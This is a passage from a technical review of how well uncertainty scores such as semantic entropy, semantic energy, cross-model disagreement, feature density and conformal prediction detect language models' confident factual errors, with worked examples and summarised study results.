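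The models got some questions wrong that they could otherwise answer correctly when the questions followed ordinary instructions, such as a request for clear and accurate answers. The error rate on these questions was 4 to 5 per cent on TriviaQA and 7 to 11 per cent on Natural Questions. For example, Gemma-2-9B could correctly name a solid with five flat faces as a pentahedron, but it answered "pentagon" after an instruction to offer only correct and factual information.

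To check that the models had the knowledge, Simhi and colleagues added a vector that pushed the models' internal activations towards the pattern seen with true answers. This corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors on questions classed as known, compared with 5 to 7 per cent on those classed as unknown. The difference supports the classification, although most errors in both groups remained.

Between 9 and 43 per cent of the errors on known questions were certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Measured by semantic entropy, the figures for Mistral were 11 per cent on TriviaQA and 20 per cent on Natural Questions, compared with 23 and 31 per cent for its instruction-tuned version. Estimated from its error rates, the base model was both certain and wrong on roughly 0.6 per cent of the known questions in TriviaQA and 1.8 per cent of those in Natural Questions.

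Simhi and colleagues compared a model's confident errors on Natural Questions under two different prompts, using semantic entropy to measure certainty. Of the combined set of errors, 13 to 27 per cent appeared under both prompts, compared with 4 to 10 per cent for random selections of errors of the same size. A model is therefore somewhat prone to the same confident errors under different prompts, but most of them depend on the prompt.

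*HACK* also reports that methods which refuse to answer when certainty is low did well on errors overall but badly on errors made with high certainty. The test partly guarantees this, because it selects errors for their high certainty. The result still shows that a good average across all errors can hide poor performance on the confident ones.

Both studies leave out questions where the model has the wrong fact or none at all, so their percentages do not measure the share of all errors that come with certainty. A model might well repeat a falsehood it learned from many texts more consistently than a mistake that depends on the question's phrasing.

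### Rewording the question

Repeated sampling keeps the prompt fixed, so it can miss variation that rewording would reveal. Kim and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and five sampler settings. When they used ten of the paraphrases, 62 per cent of the errors were on questions that the model answered correctly under at least one condition. They call such errors semantic illusions.

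Someone who doesn't know the right answer could not rely on the most common one, because for the median question of this kind, only 13 per cent of the rewordings produced the right answer with Llama, and 17 per cent with Gemma. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. The variation in the answers would at least be a warning.

Confabulations, as Kim and colleagues define them, made up another 36 per cent of the errors, and in the remaining 2 per cent the model expressed doubt. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4 per cent of the errors and expressions of doubt rose to 32 per cent. The model would therefore have hedged many of the answers that looked confident if the prompt had included that instruction.

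The confabulations that remained were harder to detect. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 50 per cent of them on average, up from 34 per cent before the instruction. The detectors differed widely, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so the average is a poor guide to how any one of them performed.

Although stubborn errors are individually harder to catch, most of the errors the detectors missed were ones that some rewording could have exposed. With the new instruction, semantic illusions made up 64 per cent of errors, and the detectors missed 36 per cent of them, or about 23 per cent of all errors. Missed confabulations made up only 2 per cent of all errors.

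### Do larger models repeat their errors more?

Yeom and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 3,000 short factual questions each. For every wrong answer, they added up the model's probabilities for all the first tokens that could have begun the right answer. They call an error a commitment failure if this total was at least 0.2.

| Llama model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Commitment failures with a wrong first token |
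|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3%) |
| 3 billion | 2,054 | 577 (28%) | 157 (8%) |
| 8 billion | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 (9%) |
| 70 billion | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10%) |

The percentages are shares of each model's wrong answers. Larger models made fewer errors, but in a larger share of those errors they assigned substantial probability to a correct first token. The Qwen models showed the same trend, with the share rising from 16 to 41 per cent.

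The last column is the stronger evidence that a model had the answer available but gave another. In about 80 per cent of commitment failures, the model started with a suitable token and then continued with the wrong ones. Yeom and colleagues give the example of a model that should answer "Adam Smith" but writes "Adam Levine". But many names begin with "Adam", so a high probability for that token is weak evidence that the model was close to answering "Adam Smith".

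In wrong answers whose first token was already wrong, the probability of that token rose with model size in the instruction-tuned models, from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama and from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen. In models without instruction tuning, it stayed near 0.30 at every size. This result fits the earlier argument that post-training can remove variation, and it covers more models than the GPT-4 calibration plots.

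However, most commitment failures are not unanimous errors. If the right answer has a probability of 0.2, at least one of ten samples will give it 89 per cent of the time, and the semantic entropy will be above zero. The results show that larger instruction-tuned models put more probability on their wrong choices, but not that they make the same wrong choice every time. The percentages also may not apply to the leading commercial models of 2026, because the results come from weaker, open models.

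### Can the logits separate unanimous answers?

To address this, Ma and colleagues propose using the logits, the scores that the softmax converts into probabilities. The softmax discards information, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10. Earlier studies of image classifiers had found higher logits on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones, so Ma and colleagues suggest that the level of the logits indicates how well training has prepared a model for a question.

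Their score, semantic energy, begins with the same sampling and grouping as semantic entropy. For each answer, it then takes the logits of the tokens that the model actually wrote, averages them and reverses the sign. The energy of a group adds these averages up and divides by the total number of samples:

$$E(C_k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in C_k}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\bigl(-z_{i,t}\bigr)$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$ and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its token $t$. Lower energy means less uncertainty.

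Suppose ten answers to one question all agree and have an average logit of 20, while ten answers to another question all agree and have an average of 15. Both sets have a semantic entropy of zero, but their energies are −20 and −15, so the second answer counts as less certain. Energy also depends on how many answers agree. If only six of the ten answers to the first question agreed, that group would have an energy of −12.

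Ma and colleagues compared the two scores by AUROC, first on all questions and then only on those with unanimous answers.

| Model and questions | Entropy, all | Energy, all | Entropy, unanimous | Energy, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.500 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.500 | 0.589 |
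| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.500 | 0.658 |

Semantic entropy scores 0.5 on unanimous answers because it gives all of them zero. Semantic energy averages 0.634, so the logits contain some evidence of error that the samples do not show, but not enough for a reliable warning. A semantic energy threshold that keeps 95 per cent of the right unanimous answers would also keep 80 to 88 per cent of the wrong ones.

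It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the level of the logits, which is lost when they are converted to probabilities. Ma and colleagues compared their score only with semantic entropy, but token probabilities also differ between answers on which all samples agree. In *The Alignment Paradox*, the entropy of token probabilities ranked confident answers better than agreement among samples did, though with other models and questions. Comparing Ma and colleagues' score directly with token probabilities would show whether the logits add anything.

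There is also a theoretical weakness, because cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities, so training does not directly make the level of the logits meaningful. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, but they say the loss stays the same when the logits are scaled. It stays the same only when a constant is added to all of them. They attribute the useful behaviour of the logits to side effects of how training starts and how it restrains the weights, and another model might not have them.

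### Is this only clustering?

Chen and colleagues object that most uncertainty methods for language models are unsupervised clustering. This description fits semantic entropy best, since grouping answers is one of its steps. It also fits methods that represent the answers as a graph. These methods give every pair of answers a similarity, build a matrix from the similarities and compute a score from its eigenvalues. If answers with the same meaning have a similarity of 1 and all others 0, the score equals the number of groups. The 6-3-1 split then scores 3, and ten matching answers score 1 whether or not they are right.

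The argument is more strained for methods that prompt a model to judge whether its own answer is true and use the probability of "True" as the score, because these methods don't sample or group anything. Chen and colleagues reply that the model's internal signals form separate clusters for high and low scores, and they plot this for one model on one dataset. But the model computes the score from those same signals, so we would expect them to differ. Such a score involves no check against the facts, whether or not the method counts as clustering.

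Chen and colleagues also count semantic energy as a clustering method. It does group answers, but its results on unanimous answers show that a score can use a model's outputs without depending only on how they cluster.

Their other complaint is that the scores depend on arbitrary choices, such as the sampler's temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the same model look more certain, as the cat-dog-bird example showed. Near a temperature of zero, every sample is the same, so the score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

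Different methods also flag different questions. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B on a set of science questions and took the tenth that each method rated most uncertain. For a pair of methods, they divided the number of questions both flagged by the number at least one flagged. The result was 0.13 for semantic entropy paired with the graph method, and 0.08 for semantic entropy paired with the "True" probability. Two random tenths would give about 0.05, so the agreement was only a little better than chance.

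The main reply to Chen and colleagues is that these scores rank errors fairly well on average. Ma and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77 for semantic entropy, well above chance, and a method that removes many errors with few drawbacks is worth having. But two sets of questions can give the same AUROC and very different error rates among unanimous answers. In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, 80 per cent of the model's right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones are unanimous in each set. A score that records only whether the answers were unanimous has an AUROC of 0.75 on both sets, but 20 per cent of the unanimous answers are wrong on the easy set and 60 per cent are wrong on the hard set.

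The AUROC also depends on how answers are graded. Some studies count an answer as correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer, and others use another language model to grade it. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that changing the threshold for a correct answer changes which uncertainty method scores best.

They recommend measuring how many errors a score flags when it flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of right answers. This would show whether the highest scores are trustworthy, but it is an odd test for confident errors. A limit this strict requires a very high threshold, and the errors above it are the ones whose samples vary most. Their other suggestion, to compute the AUROC only on answers with low uncertainty, suits confident errors better and is close to what Ma and colleagues did with unanimous answers.

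### When the answers ought to vary

Repetition means something different when a question has several right answers. Tomov and colleagues, whose theorems show why entropy works for questions with one answer, built a benchmark of questions with several. They took 468 questions from the MAQA collection and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and estimated the true distribution of answers to each. For a question asking for an essential component of the fire triangle, heat, fuel and oxygen appeared with the question's key terms 31, 32 and 25 times in the English Wikipedia, so their estimated probabilities are 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

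An uncertainty score did well if it ranked questions by the model's epistemic error. The grade is similar to an AUROC. It is the probability that the question with the larger error in a pair gets the higher score.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy, Gemma 3-12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, Qwen 2.5-14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
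| Mutual information, the three models together | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The fire triangle shows why the results get much worse. Suppose three models are asked to name one of its parts, which are heat, fuel and oxygen. The first gives each right answer as often as it appears in Wikipedia. The second answers "oxygen" 98 per cent of the time and divides the rest between heat and fuel. The third answers "water" 98 per cent of the time and divides the rest among the three right answers.

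| Model | Semantic entropy | Epistemic error | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the frequencies | 1.09 | 0 | 100% |
| Nearly always "oxygen" | 0.11 | 2.18 | 100% |
| Nearly always "water" | 0.12 | 3.92 | 2% |

The model with no epistemic error has by far the highest entropy. The other two have almost the same entropy, though one is always right and the other nearly always wrong. Tomov and colleagues found that many scores did worse than chance on the most ambiguous questions, as would happen if models often behaved like those in the first two rows.

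The second row also shows a limit of the benchmark. Someone who asks that model for one component of the fire triangle gets a correct answer every time, yet the model's epistemic error is large because it rarely mentions heat or fuel. The benchmark tests how well a score tracks a model's distance from a particular distribution, not how well it detects wrong answers. Wikipedia frequencies are also a debatable standard for the truth. Tomov and colleagues got similar distributions from other collections of text, but acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies with unlimited data.

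*Why Don't You Know?* accepted any valid answer as correct, which is closer to what a user wants. It compared 539 questions that have one right answer with versions that have several, such as a request to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. It tested five models, including the commercial model GPT-4.1. The grade measures how much accuracy improves as a system rejects its most uncertain answers, where 0 is no better than rejecting at random and 1 is perfect.

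Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several. The score for the models' own stated confidence fell further, from 0.611 to 0.262. Semantic entropy is therefore a weaker guide to mistakes when a question has several right answers, but it still has some value, even though a score of 0.52 on MAQA might suggest it is nearly useless.

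## What can reveal a confident error?

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" all ten times it is asked for Australia's capital. An eleventh sample is unlikely to reveal the error, but a different model might answer "Canberra", an atlas would give the correct answer, and a record of the model's past mistakes might show that it is often wrong about capitals. All of these add information that the model's own probabilities lack, although none is infallible.

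### Asking other language models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers with one another and with the answers of other models. A separate network converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the answers are. Let $S_{\text{within}}$ be the average similarity between two answers from the same model, and $S_{\text{across}}$ the average similarity between one of its answers and one from another model. The score has two parts:

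$$\underbrace{(1-S_{\text{within}})}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{(S_{\text{within}}-S_{\text{across}})}_{\text{epistemic}}=\underbrace{1-S_{\text{across}}}_{\text{total}}$$

The similarity among the model's own answers cancels out, so the total is how much its answers differ from those of the other models. In the table, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they name the same city and 0 if they don't.

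| The model's answers | The other models' answers | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "Canberra" | All "Canberra" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All "Sydney" | All "Canberra" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All "Canberra" | All "Sydney" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All "Sydney" | All "Sydney" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half "Canberra", half "Sydney" | All "Canberra" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The epistemic part is high for a model that always answers "Sydney" when the others answer "Canberra", which reveals the error. It is just as high for a model that is right when all the others are wrong, and it is zero when every model answers "Sydney". It can also be zero when the models differ, as in the last row, because it measures only how much more a model agrees with itself than with the others.

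Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks: seven sets of questions, a set of school mathematics problems, translation from German, and summaries of news articles. Each task had 100 prompts. They compared total uncertainty, computed from two answers from each of the five models, with the aleatoric part, computed from ten answers from one model, so that both measures used ten answers. They used a larger language model to judge which answers were correct.

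Across all tasks and models, the AUROC rose from 0.707 with one model to 0.746 with five. The table shows results for six of the tasks, averaged over the five models. The accuracies are for a system that rejects the 20 per cent of answers with the highest scores.

| Task | AUROC, one model | AUROC, five models | Accuracy, one model | Accuracy, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 0.58 | 0.73 | 66.2% | 69.2% |
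| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| Translation | 0.74 | 0.87 | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.65 | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 75.0% | 73.0% |

At this rejection rate, accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across all ten tasks. But when Hamidieh and colleagues averaged the error rate over every possible rejection rate, it fell on all ten tasks, from a mean of 31.5 per cent to 26.8 per cent. Most of the improvement must therefore come when a system accepts only the few answers that look safest.

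Among the 5 per cent of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, where the model hardly varied, the epistemic part was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Some earlier methods would have skipped these cases because they consulted other models only when the first model's own answers varied. However, a user cannot work out from this difference how many confident errors a threshold would catch, or how many right answers it would flag by mistake. The group is also small, at 250 of the 5,000 answers.

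Taking more samples from one model did not work as well as using several models. In a further test on TriviaQA, twenty answers from one model gave an average AUROC of 0.77, while a single answer from each of five models gave 0.89. Comparing a model with slightly altered copies of itself also worked less well than comparing it with models from other developers. The individual figures are rough, though, because two answers from each of five models gave an AUROC of 0.87 for Llama on TriviaQA in this test and 0.78 in the main one.

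The method works best when a question has many possible wrong answers but only one right answer, which every model would phrase the same way. If there are several good answers, as with summaries, the models can disagree without any of them being wrong.

Consulting weaker models can also make the score worse. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on the mathematics problems, at 69 per cent, and its AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.63 when the score included the others. The epistemic part alone had an AUROC of 0.35, so it was usually higher for Llama's right answers than for its wrong ones. This is presumably because the weaker models got many of the problems wrong that Llama got right.

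### When the models make the same mistake

Comparing a model's answer with those of other models cannot reveal an error that they all share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent.

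The 87 per cent figure may be inflated. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model got wrong counts as 100 per cent.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, although the vote did beat the average model, which answered 74.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Fifteen models with that accuracy and independent errors would have produced a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time, so shared errors greatly reduced the vote's accuracy.

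They also report that 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

Disagreement can still be a useful warning when voting fails. All 15 models were wrong on only five questions, so at least one other model disagreed with Gemini on at least 24 of its 29 errors, or 83 per cent. But disagreement also produces many false alarms. All the models were right on only 95 questions, so at least one disagreed with Gemini on 181 of its 276 right answers.

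Some of the shared errors occurred because the models lacked information. Several of the hardest questions were about a document the models did not have or a court ruling too recent to be in their training data, and comparing models cannot supply that information.

Similar agreement appears in much larger collections of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 71 models on HELM, a benchmark whose questions have three wrong options. Two models that are both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. The actual rate was well above this, and reached 97 per cent for two closely related Llama models. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size. It was also higher for more accurate models, which suggests that disagreement could become less useful for detecting errors as models improve.

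Part of this agreement may come from the multiple-choice format. If two models favour option C when they are unsure, they will often choose the same wrong option without sharing a false belief. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested this by rotating the options for 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the strongest shared pattern in the models' results followed the option letter rather than the question. But this pattern depended on one very small model, so it probably does not explain why the most accurate models agree.

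A user needs to know how often a second model repeats the first model's errors, which can differ from how often the two agree when both fail. Suppose two models each get 20 per cent of questions wrong, both fail on 10 per cent, and they give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of these shared failures. The second model then repeats 30 per cent of the first model's errors and gives a different answer in the other 70 per cent.

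*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that takes account of how often the models fail together. Each model answers every question five times, and every answer from model $i$ forms a pair with every answer from model $j$. The measure is the number of pairs with the same wrong answer divided by the number with at least one wrong answer:

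$$\frac{\sum_q\sum_{a\neq y_q} c_{iq}(a)\,c_{jq}(a)}{\sum_q\bigl[n_{iq}\,n_{jq}-c_{iq}(y_q)\,c_{jq}(y_q)\bigr]}$$

Here $c_{iq}(a)$ is the number of times model $i$ gives answer $a$ to question $q$, $n_{iq}$ is the total number of answers it gives to $q$, and $y_q$ is the right answer. In the example above, the measure is 0.06/0.30, or 0.2, even though the models agree in 60 per cent of their shared failures.

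#### How much disagreement is left?

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate how far correlated errors limit a vote on true-or-false questions. They give each question a random ease $U$, which is the same for every model, and each model its own random component $\xi$. Both follow a standard bell curve. A model answers wrongly when

$$\sqrt{\rho}\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi<\tau$$

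where $\rho$ is the correlation between models, and $\tau$ determines each model's error rate $\varepsilon$. With an unlimited number of models, the individual components average out, and most of the models are wrong whenever $\sqrt{\rho}\,U<\tau$. Even the best way of combining the votes is then wrong with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the bell curve below $x$. On medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues estimated correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 between models of the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. On film reviews, which are easier, the average correlation was 0.90. The table applies their model to an unlimited number of language models that are each right 80 per cent of the time.

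| Correlation | Questions that most models get wrong | Questions that more than 90% of models get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 19% | 9% |

Voting removes only about half of the errors, even when the models come from different families. But more than 90 per cent of these models are wrong together on only 0.4 per cent of questions, so when the majority is wrong, a substantial minority almost always disagrees. Near-unanimous errors are about ten times as common among models from one family.

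The assumed bell curve matched the number of simultaneous errors among 12 real models fairly well. It may still underestimate the effect of widespread misconceptions, which could cause almost every model to give the same wrong answer to questions that are not otherwise difficult.

### Does the input resemble the training data?

Feature density needs only one network. A classifier's last hidden layer converts each image into a vector of features $z$, from which the network calculates the logits. After training, an engineer fits a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class, with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$. The density of a new image's features is

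$$q(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in class $c$. A low density means that the network rarely produced such features for its training images.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes equal numbers of cats and dogs by a single feature, which has a mean of 0 for cats and 4 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. An image with a value of 2 could be either animal, so the ideal prediction is 50-50. At 4, the prediction is "dog" with a probability of 0.9997. At 10, the probability is even closer to 1, but the feature density is only about fifteen billionths of its value at 4. Feature density can therefore reveal errors on inputs far from the training data, where confidence rises without justification.

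Feature density can work well on image benchmarks. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs was 0.98, about the same as for the entropy of five networks. The entropy of a single network scored 0.94. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, feature density had an AUROC of only 0.71 on ImageNet-O, a collection of unfamiliar objects chosen because they mislead ImageNet classifiers.

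The method assumes that the network gives unfamiliar images unfamiliar features. Training does not guarantee this, because a network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs can ignore whatever distinguishes a dog from a fox. A fox image then gets a dog's features and therefore a high density. Engineers can reduce this problem with connections that carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, and with limits on how far each layer can stretch the differences between inputs.

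A model can still get a familiar input wrong. If annotators labelled huskies "wolf", a new photograph of a husky will have a high density, and the model will confidently mislabel it. The closely related Mahalanobis score had the same weakness on ordinary images.

### Learning from past errors

A second network can learn to predict a model's errors from many of the model's answers, each labelled right or wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) compares two such detectors, LARS and SAPLMA, with methods that need no training on labelled errors. LARS uses the question, the answer and the probability of each token in the answer. SAPLMA uses the activations in one of the model's hidden layers, which may contain information that the output probabilities do not.

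The tests used 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 school mathematics problems and a set of biographies, which contain many separate claims. The table gives AUROCs for answers by Llama-3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. SAPLMA needs a model's activations, which GPT-4o-mini does not provide.

| Method | Llama: trivia | Llama: maths | Llama: biographies | GPT: trivia | GPT: maths | GPT: biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
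| LARS | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.677 | 0.852 | 0.840 | 0.640 |
| SAPLMA | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.651 | – | – | – |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.813 | 0.735 | 0.681 |
| Checking by other models | 0.632 | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.778 | 0.933 | 0.671 |
| Google search | 0.672 | – | – | 0.779 | – | – |

The trained detectors were the best methods on short answers in all but one case, but they did slightly worse than semantic entropy on biographies. Biographies were harder for most of the methods, so this is not clear evidence that the detectors failed to transfer, although LARS's performance fell more than semantic entropy's did. Kang and colleagues list transfer to new subjects and new models among the main difficulties of training a detector.

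A detector can perform well without learning anything about whether individual answers are true. Suppose a model answers 500 geography questions, of which it gets 90 per cent right, and 500 sports questions, of which it gets 40 per cent right. A detector that gives every sports question the same high score and every geography question the same low score has an AUROC of 0.77. On a new set of only geography questions, its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives the model's errors the same score as its right answers.

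A trained detector therefore relies on its labelled examples being similar to the answers it will classify. Replacing the language model can make them dissimilar even if the questions stay the same, because the new model makes different errors and may have entirely different activations. The detector is also a neural network, so it can make confident errors too.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses labelled examples, but it replaces the single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. For a classifier and a target of 90 per cent, the simplest version works as follows:

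1. Take $n$ labelled examples that were not in the training set. For each, compute a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right class.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the one in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new input, include every class $c$ for which $1-p_c$ is no higher than the threshold.

The guarantee requires the labelled examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The score of the new input's correct class is then equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking. That score is at or below the threshold at least 90 per cent of the time, so the set contains the correct class at least that often. This holds even if the network's probabilities are badly calibrated.

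The guarantee holds on average, so it does not rule out confident errors. With a threshold of 0.6, a set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.4. If the network labels a photograph of a dog "cat" with a probability of 0.99, the set contains only "cat". The set's small size suggests certainty, but it omits the correct class, which the guarantee allows for some inputs.

The misses can also be concentrated in one group. Suppose 90 per cent of photographs are sharp and the rest are blurred. If the sets contain the right class for 94 per cent of the sharp photographs and only 54 per cent of the blurred ones, the overall figure is still 90 per cent. An engineer who can identify the blurred photographs can choose a separate threshold for them.

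A shift in the data breaks exchangeability. For example, suppose a two-class network gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 950 of 1,000 labelled examples. The score of the right class, which is one minus its probability, is then 0.05 in 950 cases and 0.95 in the other 50. For a target of 90 per cent, the threshold is the 901st smallest score, which is 0.05, so every prediction set contains only the favoured class. If accuracy later falls to 70 per cent while the confidence stays at 0.95, the sets contain the right class only 70 per cent of the time.

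Like temperature scaling, conformal prediction corrects a rate over many predictions without adding information about the individual input. But it works with any score, including one that uses feature density or disagreement between models. With such a score, its prediction sets may better show which inputs are doubtful, although the guarantee still holds only on average.

### Checking answers against outside evidence

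A search engine or database can contain facts that no model has learned. Kang and colleagues give the example of asking how many goals Lionel Messi has scored this year. The right answer changes during the year, but the model's answer and its uncertainty score stay the same until someone updates the model or gives it newer information.

In their tests, however, checking trivia answers with Google searches gave AUROCs of 0.672 and 0.779, below those of semantic entropy. An automatic check can fail because the query is poor, the search misses the relevant page, or the program comparing the answer with the page misreads either one. AUROCs over all answers also do not measure how well a check catches confident errors, which semantic entropy misses.

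Even a fairly unreliable check can be valuable when a model's answers are unanimous. Suppose a model gives 600 unanimous answers, of which 60 are wrong, and a search used to check them rejects 60 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones. This leaves 486 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 4.7 per cent. This assumes that the check catches unanimous errors as well as it catches other errors. It might catch fewer of them if the model learned those errors from pages that the search also finds.

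A model that searches documents before answering can still be wrong. Manrique and colleagues cite earlier research that found that commercial legal tools that search a database first, such as Lexis+ AI, answered incorrectly 17 to 33 per cent of the time. A model can retrieve the wrong document or misinterpret the right one, so someone has to compare the answer with the source.

Checking legal citations can reveal errors. When the 15 models answered questions on Colombian law in their own words, only about half of the legal sources they cited were correct. The rest were the wrong source or did not exist. Looking up a citation in an official database quickly reveals an invented one, but recognising that a real law does not apply usually takes legal knowledge.

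Counting how many web pages support an answer is less reliable than consulting one authoritative source, because many pages may repeat the same falsehood.
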